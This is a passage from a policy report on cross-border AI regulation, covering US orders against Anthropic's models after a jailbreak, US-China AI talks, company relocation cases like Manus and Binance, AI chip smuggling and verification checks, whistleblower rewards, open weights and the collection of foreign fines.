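The government's main reason was the jailbreak. Mythos's skill at hacking had alarmed officials, and a safeguard that users can bypass offers little protection once a model is public. Speed also mattered, since writing a general standard could have taken months. The EU's interim measures are also quick, but they apply to suspected breaches of published duties.

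Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards in general, so it did not justify removing the models. Earlier that month he had proposed mandatory outside testing, with a power to stop high-risk releases. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models but said the process must be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

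Others objected to the lack of a clear legal process. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the legal basis. One member, Lori Trahan, said that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest models. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued because the order, which was aimed at its AI supplier, had cut off Legion's developers in Canada.

Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, said that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in how the government treats developers, but his earlier work makes him hard to dismiss as an opponent of the administration.

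The critics' objections to the process hold even if the government was right about the danger. It is sensible to keep the details of a jailbreak secret while it still works, but the government could do that and still disclose its standard for a serious jailbreak, the evidence it accepts that a developer has fixed one, and the time it will take to decide. Commerce could also have published a short account of its reasons once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak.

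Jassy's role raises a related problem. Amazon is a well-informed gatekeeper because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops competing models. A regime that relies on reports from such companies needs someone independent to check the reports before it imposes a penalty.

### Voluntary review and the White House accord

The June order on voluntary review, Executive Order 14409, asks developers to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Several departments, including the Treasury, were to develop classified tests to determine which models the order covers and to assess those models. The order sets no penalty for declining, but the export controls followed about two weeks later, so developers might reasonably doubt that they can decline without consequences.

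Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework. It was still unclear which models it covered, who could see it, and whether a developer that took part could also share its model with other governments. The last question matters for any regime with more than one member, because if American rules prevented Larkfield from showing its model to evaluators in country C, C could punish it for following those rules.

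On 29 September, six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a broader White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| | June review order | September accord |
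|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Federal agencies | The company and its auditor |
| What they check | Individual models before release | The company's own controls |
| Formal penalty for refusing | None | None |

Agency testing and audits could complement each other. An agency can test a model for dangerous skills without learning much about how its developer handles incidents, while an auditor could examine incident handling without learning much about the model's skills. Both depend heavily on what happens after a bad result. An auditor who finds a serious fault will accomplish little if the company can keep the finding private, replace the auditor and continue.

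Congress has considered turning some of this into law. In June, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Larkfield submitted its report 65 days late, so it could owe up to $65 million under this draft, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

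For three years, the draft would also block state laws on developing AI models, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Stronger federal rules would replace state rules that are in force or soon will be. This could be a good exchange if the federal regulator enforces the new rules. By November, Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill.

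### Talks with China

When the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, they had already held the first session. It took place in the United States during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led the session.

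The United States and China then announced, during President Xi's visit to Washington, a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November, while Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House said it would happen by November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually help the two countries agree on what a dangerous model is. They would need that agreement before either could accept a listing by an outside body.

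Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, each government can describe the promise in its own way, so it would be hard to accuse either of breaking it.

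UDN reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The incident channel has not been publicly tested, and nobody has explained which incidents either government would have to report.

The talks may have weakened the Entity List, because officials held back listings to avoid upsetting Beijing. In a tiered regime, the prospect of a listing is supposed to give the other side a reason to negotiate. If the United States withholds listings to keep talks going, China can avoid them just by attending.

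Events in November suggest officials may have been too cautious. Commerce issued its data-centre rule three days before Trump and Xi met. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", but the leaders still met, and UDN reported two days later that preparations for the AI dialogue were continuing. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nevertheless saw the new curbs as a test of the truce. Listing DeepSeek would be a harder test, since it is one of China's best-known AI companies, whereas the companies Commerce listed on 23 November were all based in South-East Asia.

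## Evidence on relocation and market withdrawal

Critics of AI regulation often warn that developers will leave. A developer can move its legal seat, staff or training runs, or stop selling in a market. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, apply to developers that sell in a market wherever they are based, so a developer can avoid most duties under them only by leaving that market.

Suppose country C's law covers every model sold to people in C. Larkfield, with its directors in A and its machines in B, has these options:

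| Response | What Larkfield can escape | What it still owes C |
|---|---|---|
| Move the legal seat | A's company law and A's own AI rules | Every duty on models it sells in C |
| Move staff | Employment and whistleblower law where they used to work | The same duties, though C may find witnesses harder to reach |
| Move training runs | B's rules on data centres, power and copying training data | Duties on the finished model |
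| Leave the market | Duties that depend on selling in C | Fines for past breaches, and possibly liability for harm its models cause in C |

The place of training matters more in copyright law. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The EU AI Act is meant to close this gap. Under its Recital 106, developers that sell in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they train.

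### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters and staff and left the Chinese market within about a year. It isn't a frontier developer, because its AI agents run largely on other companies' models, but the outcome of its move is better documented than that of any other AI company's.

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, had been incorporated in Singapore since August 2023 but did most of its work in China, according to TechNode (2025). A Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company then replaced the Beijing-centred structure, according to UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. In June 2025 Manus moved its headquarters. It transferred 40 core engineers from a staff of 120, laid off the rest, and stopped serving customers in China.

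Manus's founders relocated the company mainly to satisfy American investment rules, which largely bar investment in Chinese AI (Fortune, 2026). The US Treasury was reviewing a $75 million investment in Manus that the American fund Benchmark had led. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether safety rules drive companies away.

On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to Reuters. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* records that China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January. In March the authorities summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving China. By then Meta had built Manus into its advertising systems.

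On 27 April China's state planning commission prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. Crellin (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the commission's statement was one line long. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules from 2021. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the regulators disregarded Manus's Singapore address because the technology, the founders and much of the data came from China. This is plausible, but the commission didn't publish its reasons.

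Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Manus's earlier investors, including Tencent, planned to buy it back for about $2 billion. Manus has stayed in Singapore, though it at one point considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

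The Manus buyback plan made Tencent the largest shareholder, with a minority stake, and left out Benchmark, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that Manus began hiring a team later that month to build products for China. In October it raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* notes that press reports had valued Manus at $4 billion, twice Meta's offer, and that both founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore.

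### How China kept its hold

China reversed the sale without help from Singapore's courts. The founders were in Beijing, and Meta had its own reasons to comply. Although Meta's apps are blocked in China, Chinese companies use them to advertise to customers elsewhere, and these companies supplied about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024.

A regulator with less power over individuals would have found this harder. Fortune reports that Beijing routinely stops people it might investigate from leaving the country. Larkfield's regulator in country C could hardly do that to executives who have never lived there, and most democracies would need a court's approval to do it to anyone.

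Other Chinese companies have also gained little from basing themselves in Singapore. TikTok set up its international headquarters there but still faced an American ban. It avoided the ban only when its parent, ByteDance, formed a majority American-owned joint venture in early 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. The fashion retailer Shein moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2022, but by April 2026 it had not managed to list its shares anywhere.

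China may now restrict the technology as well as the deals. According to RTP, the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering adding AI agents to its export control list. A start-up that copied Manus would then need permission to take its code abroad, even without a sale to an American company.

### Products that arrive late in Europe

Leading developers have withheld products from Europe much more often than they have relocated. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The four companies delayed or withheld about 40 of these models (11%) in the EU relative to the United States.

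Data protection law was the main cause of slow LLM rollout in Europe, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). For the study, GovAI judged the causes from public sources, often the companies' own explanations, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators. The study has not been peer reviewed. Its data also end before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers, so it can't show how companies respond to enforced safety rules.

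In June 2026, Apple announced that it would withhold its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offer it on Macs there (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires Apple to open iOS and iPadOS to rivals but does not cover macOS. The assistant and the customers are the same in both cases, so the law almost certainly explains the difference.

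Apple offered to launch Siri AI at once and give rival assistants access gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Apple still had to decide whether sharing access was worse than disappointing European customers. It had made a similar choice in 2024, when it held back its first AI features from European iPhones until about six months after the American launch.

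Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. It at least partly followed through. The licence for Llama 3.2 barred people and companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models directly, but let Europeans use products that others had built with them. An American company could therefore build a product with these models and sell it in the EU, but a company based there could not legally do the same.

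Meta sold its smart glasses in Europe without their AI features, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google's AI Overviews reached some European countries nine months after the United States.

Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organization BEUC told Euronews that consumers miss nothing if a company can't guarantee that its product respects the law. An Italian case supports him. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Pant's argument is weaker when a company withholds a harmless feature because it doesn't understand the rule.

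### Threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. That September it announced an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI did not carry out the threat, but making it may have helped the company, since legislators were still negotiating the Act.

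OpenAI has delayed some features in Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links these delays to the AI Act, Apple's to the Digital Markets Act and Meta's to data protection law. A threat to withhold one product is more believable than a threat to leave Europe, because a company that withholds one product keeps most of its European income.

Opponents of California's vetoed SB 1047 warned that it would drive developers out of the state. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco nearly a year after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 is much milder, so the warning about SB 1047 remains untested.

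### The argument for deregulation and Abiri's reply

Developers have claimed more broadly that rules determine where AI gets built. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". OpenAI expected talent to follow the training. Anthropic warned American officials that a shortage of electricity, rather than regulation, might force developers to relocate overseas.

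Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes these statements and argues that governments are wrong to give up safety rules for speed. He uses the term "low drag assumption" for the belief that oversight slows development enough to matter. In response, he cites Anu Bradford's argument that Europe's technology companies lag mainly because of fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. He also notes that China, the rival that developers usually mention, has its own binding AI rules. A mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

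Some of Abiri's other evidence is less convincing. In a British programme that let financial companies test products under supervision, successful firms raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chose the participants and presumably favoured promising ones. Abiri also says investment flows towards regulated markets. By his own figures, private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, so regulation can hardly be what attracts most of it. He concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

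The observed cases support Abiri on relocation. No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or main training runs to escape safety rules, whereas Manus moved because of investment rules. The cases support the developers on the narrower point that European rules have delayed products. OpenAI's claim about training is hardest to judge, because it concerns data centres that haven't been built yet, and a company that chooses Texas over France for its next site doesn't have to disclose that a law influenced the choice.

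### Banks, factories and ships

Researchers have studied for decades how other industries respond to uneven rules. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) examined bank lending in Britain from 1998 to 2007, when the British regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised and changed it over time. These requirements applied to British banks and the local subsidiaries of foreign banks, but branches of foreign banks answered to their home countries' regulators.

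When the requirements tightened, regulated banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the cut. None of the regulated banks needed to move, because customers could switch to a lender that the rule didn't cover. The same could happen in AI if a country regulated only developers with offices there, but a law that covered every developer selling there would avoid this.

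In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act's amendments imposed stricter rules on polluting plants in counties with dirty air, so Hanna could compare companies with different exposure to those rules. The rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, which they might have done if they were simply looking for the weakest laws.

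Factories seem to move more readily within a country than abroad. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that between 1972 and 1987 strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties. Some of those jobs will have gone to the other counties, so the national loss was smaller. American states that regulate AI developers could face similar relocation, since moving from California to Texas is far easier than moving abroad. However, SB 53 would still cover a developer that sold its models in California.

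Shipowners can change a ship's legal home by registering it under another country's flag, without changing anything else. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom et al., 2010) reviews public records on illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean from 1995 to 2009. As the countries managing the fishery increased patrols and blacklisted ships, owners changed the ships' names, flags and ports. The share of illegal ships registered in those countries fell significantly, and the new flags tended to belong to states with weaker governments. Illegal fishing still declined over the period, so reflagging weakened enforcement but did not defeat it. However, the records include only ships that were identified, so the most skilful owners may be missing.

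A shipowner can evade a blacklist for years by changing a ship's name and flag. The *Thunder*, blacklisted in 2006, kept fishing under several names and flags until 2015, when it sank after a conservation group had followed it for 110 days. Authorities can track a ship like this by its hull number, which stays the same when the name and flag change. Similarly, an AI regulator that already tracks a company's owners could also record the models the company passes to a successor.

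### Binance runs out of places

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, went further than Manus and claimed to have no headquarters. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in 2017 and moved it to Japan when China banned exchanges that year. Japan's regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration, and Binance announced a move to Malta. In February 2020, Malta's regulator said it had never authorized the company. By then, Zhao was describing Binance as decentralized.

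Throughout this time, Binance had American customers. In 2019 it announced that it would block them and direct them to a separate American exchange, but prosecutors found that staff had helped the most valuable ones stay by hiding their locations. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, accept outside monitors and leave the American market completely. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

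Binance was subject to American law wherever it was based because it served American customers, whose trades had earned it about $1.6 billion in profit, according to prosecutors. The exchange also depended on banks and business partners that would have been reluctant to deal with a company under indictment. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, yet he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He was probably protecting the exchange, since most of his fortune was in it.

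Relocating probably helped Binance delay prosecution, since it did not plead guilty until six years after its founding. A delay that long would be serious for a regulator worried about a dangerous model. Binance might have escaped American prosecutors if it had really left the American market in 2019, but it would have lost some of its best customers.

### What ties a developer to a place

Frontier developers cannot relocate as easily as Binance because they need enormous amounts of computing power. A large data centre takes years to build and connect to the grid, and Abiri cites a figure that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. But developers can rent computing power abroad without moving their headquarters, and they are becoming less dependent on American sites as Gulf states and others build large data centres. The electricity shortage that Anthropic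 described would reduce that dependence further.

Staff can relocate faster than computing hardware. Manus needed only 40 engineers to keep its product running, but frontier developers employ thousands of people, many of whom would refuse to move. A small group could still take valuable knowledge to a new company. Governments can ban people from travelling, as China did, but a ban may also prompt other founders to leave before the government considers them important enough to stop.

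Most leading developers depend on the United States for capital, because the largest investors and cloud companies are there. Manus replaced its American backers with Chinese ones within months, but a frontier developer would have to replace tens of billions of dollars in funding. Few places outside the United States, China and the Gulf could supply that much.

Export licensing increasingly restricts where developers can relocate. Advanced American chips remain under American export controls after they leave the country, so a developer can't freely ship them to a more lenient one. Models can come under the same controls within days, as happened to Anthropic's in June. The United States holds these powers and China is acquiring similar ones, so they help country C only if one of those governments chooses to use them on its behalf.

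Customers are the source of leverage that jurisdiction C can use without help from other jurisdictions, because a developer can't take them along when it leaves. This leverage weakens if the developer releases its model for free download, or keeps its best models for internal research and earns nothing from selling them.

Whether a developer leaves a market also depends on the market's size. If Larkfield makes a profit of $20 million a year in C, it will pay $5 million a year to comply and stay. If complying costs $25 million a year, it will leave. Suppose C and nine similar countries adopt the same rules, so that Larkfield can comply once for all ten. It now stands to lose $200 million a year by leaving, so it will stay and pay the $25 million.

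## Investigations of evasion

A developer that won't comply can hide what it does instead of leaving the jurisdiction. It might get restricted goods through an intermediary, trade under a name that isn't on any list, or keep its conduct below a legal threshold or out of sight. Investigators know most about the use of intermediaries, because the goods are usually AI chips and shipments leave records.

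### How many chips reach China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a company in a third country can often buy the same chips and pass them on. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity that China acquired that year.

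Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers all chip smuggling through 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

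Investigators and reporters have found about 45% of the smuggled chips if the median estimate is right, and about 19% if the top of the range is right. Nobody can observe this share directly, because it depends on undetected smuggling. The known cases are probably not typical, since American prosecutors mostly see schemes with an American seller or shipper, and careless smugglers are easier to catch. Even the 300,000 figure is not a firm minimum, because it includes allegations that no court has tested.

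Trade records provide a partly independent check on estimates of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap fits the smuggling estimates but doesn't prove them, because two countries often record goods in transit differently and not every server contains restricted chips.

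### Charges in the United States and Singapore

In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The departments valued the chips at billions of dollars.

*5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, describes two of the main cases. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2026, agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China by a similar route, with paperwork that falsely stated who would use them.

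In a third case, also from 2026, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, conspired to smuggle chips to China and deceived inspectors about where the servers were (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

Most of the reported evasion remains unproven. In one exception, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case that the Justice Department said involved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

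The Los Angeles charges cover almost three years of exports, long enough for a developer to buy chips, train a model on them and release it. Prosecutors can then punish the intermediary but may never reach the developer or recover the chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore has charged five people and six companies in its own case. The latest charges concern 917 servers that two of the companies allegedly bought despite having reason to suspect a link to crime. Singapore can seize records and question staff that American agents can't reach without its help. Malaysia has required permits to export or tranship advanced American AI chips since July 2025.

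### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Commerce blacklisted in November 2026, is a much larger case than any of these. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American officials suspect that Chinese companies have used some of it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

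The inquiry was well advanced long before the listing. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American officials and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but had announced no charges by early December 2026. The suspicion that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence is unproven.

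Commerce has made a limited formal finding. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. That could be true even if Megaspeed had never diverted a chip. Commerce therefore imposed the penalty of a designation based on the sort of evidence that would justify a watch list.

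Other governments haven't established diversion either. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had investigated Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute her, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Singapore is still examining whether Megaspeed broke its laws. Malaysia is investigating whether the company's Malaysian subsidiary re-exported its hardware, and the Malaysian prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country.

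On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations, but a person familiar with the matter said Nvidia was not a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Comparing the count with Nvidia's sales records should show whether any are missing, though a government inspector's count would be more convincing than one by a firm that Megaspeed pays. A count can't show who used the chips. Chinese developers could legally rent restricted chips overseas until the November rule, so if investigators prove that Megaspeed had Chinese customers, they will still have to prove that serving them was illegal.

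### New companies with old owners

A listing applies to a name, and a company can easily create new names. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some listed companies have formed affiliates to trade without using the listed name. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, must find these affiliates before it can list them too, as it did with Megaspeed's parent and subsidiaries.

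In September 2025, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule, which would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least half. BIS adds their stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% are enough. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a data-centre operator, the rule covers the operator, even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter.

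BIS suspended the 50% rule for a year in November 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending limits on rare-earth exports.

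Exporters would bear much of the cost of enforcing the rule. At present they can check a customer's name against a government list. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that they would also have to find out who owns each foreign customer, because the list would no longer name every restricted company. The rule counts ownership rather than control, so it would not automatically cover a company in which a listed party owns only 40%, even if that party appoints the board.

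It also wouldn't stop Larkfield's owners from starting again with a new company, since the list would name Larkfield but not them. An ownership rule adds nothing when the parent's listing is unpublished, as DeepSeek's is.

### Staying below the threshold

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies the ways companies might escape the EU AI Act's duties while appearing to follow its wording.

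Computing thresholds miss much important research even when nobody is trying to avoid them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new algorithms behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these algorithms with less than the computing power of eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. California's threshold is 100,000 times higher. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

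Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers still need large clusters to test them, and larger projects are easier to detect. But smuggling can supply those clusters without the regulator's knowledge. Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is ten times the 66,000 that would reach California's threshold in about 44 days, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. The smuggled chips are probably spread across many owners, though.

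No public investigation appears to have caught a developer hiding a training run to stay below a legal threshold. But the thresholds are new, and regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own computing use, so the lack of cases is very weak evidence that nobody does it.

### What checks can detect

Avellar and Grunewald compare checks that American officials, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. This table includes the main ones.

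| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Missing chips | Convincing replicas, chips that leave after the visit | Inspectors' time and access |
| Video inspection | Missing chips | Staged or synthetic video | Less staff time |
| Random return request | Missing chips | Chips that leave later | Work for the owner |
| Signal-delay check | Chips outside the permitted area | Chips in transit or storage | Fairly low once set up |
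| Customer check | Hidden links to restricted companies before a sale | Diversion after the sale | Exporters' research |

In a random return request, the regulator asks the owner to send back particular chips at short notice. If 10% of a company's chips are missing, a request for just 20 chosen at random has an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip.

A signal-delay check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a response within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow response is less informative, because a bad connection also causes delays. The check relies on features that let a chip prove its identity, so that a different chip can't respond in its place.

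Regulators could run delay checks continuously and send inspectors only when something looks wrong. This would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would be enough. They suggest that accredited private auditors do some of the work. No accreditation system exists yet, and the auditors would need protection from pressure by the exporters they examine.

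Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had also introduced software to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia profits from the sales it is supposed to question, so there is good reason for someone else to check its results. Lawmakers are trying to add provisions from the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying chips' locations, to the annual defence bill.

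Customer checks take place before the chips leave the seller. American exporters already have to investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about them. But Nvidia and server makers generally aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. Checks on people who rent computing power, like those proposed for cloud companies, could cover some use that checks on chip buyers miss.

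### Paying whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal things that a location check can't, such as a secret project on eight chips or an incident that a company decided not to report. Scher recommends the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, lets them report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

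The engineer who reported Larkfield would receive between $1.12 million and $3.36 million from its $11.2 million fine. The regulator would pay her only after collecting the fine, so it would not need a large budget for rewards, though its staff would still have to sort good reports from bad ones. But if Larkfield had no assets in C and refused to pay, she would get nothing. A regulator that deals with foreign developers should probably offer a fixed minimum reward, especially for evidence that prevents harm before there is a fine to share.

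Whistleblowing depends on human involvement in a project. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about each project.

### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these replies depend on the regulator being able to do something useful after it discovers a violation. It can do much less when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can copy the files, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the original download but can't recall the copies.

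For dangerous capabilities, the important checks have to come before release. In June, Anthropic could cut off public access to Mythos and Fable because it had not published their weights. If Larkfield had published its model's weights on day 30, the sales ban on day 204 would have come almost six months too late. A daily fine until Larkfield recalled every copy would never have ended, because Larkfield could not have recalled them all. A fixed fine might have deterred the next developer, but it would not have made the published model any safer.

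Publishing weights has benefits for oversight too. Outside researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, which makes some faults harder to hide. A regulator can also order hospitals and cloud companies in its territory to stop using the model, and most will obey, but people who want it for a cyberattack will keep their copies.

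## Court and regulator records on cross-border penalties

Even a regulator that catches a violation in time may never collect the fine. The Larkfield example assumed that the company would pay the $11.2 million it owed country C. Since 2022, European regulators have fined a real AI company that has no office in Europe, and none of them appears to have received any money.

### Why foreign courts won't collect fines

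A regulator can decide that its law applies to a company, notify the company and impose a fine without anyone else's help. But if the company keeps its money abroad, the regulator needs a court there to order payment, and courts in most countries refuse to enforce foreign penalties. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in 1825. Most American states have since adopted a uniform law on foreign judgments that does not cover fines and taxes, and English courts follow a similar rule.

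When courts refuse to enforce foreign penalties, they avoid carrying out policies their own legislature never approved. They also avoid deciding which foreign governments' penalties are fair.

Compensation is easier to collect abroad than a fine. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish a wrong against the public from laws that compensate a private person. If a hospital in C won $3 million in damages from Larkfield, it would have a better chance of collecting the money in A than C's regulator would have of collecting a fine there. A regime could therefore give victims a right to sue, although this helps only after someone has suffered harm.

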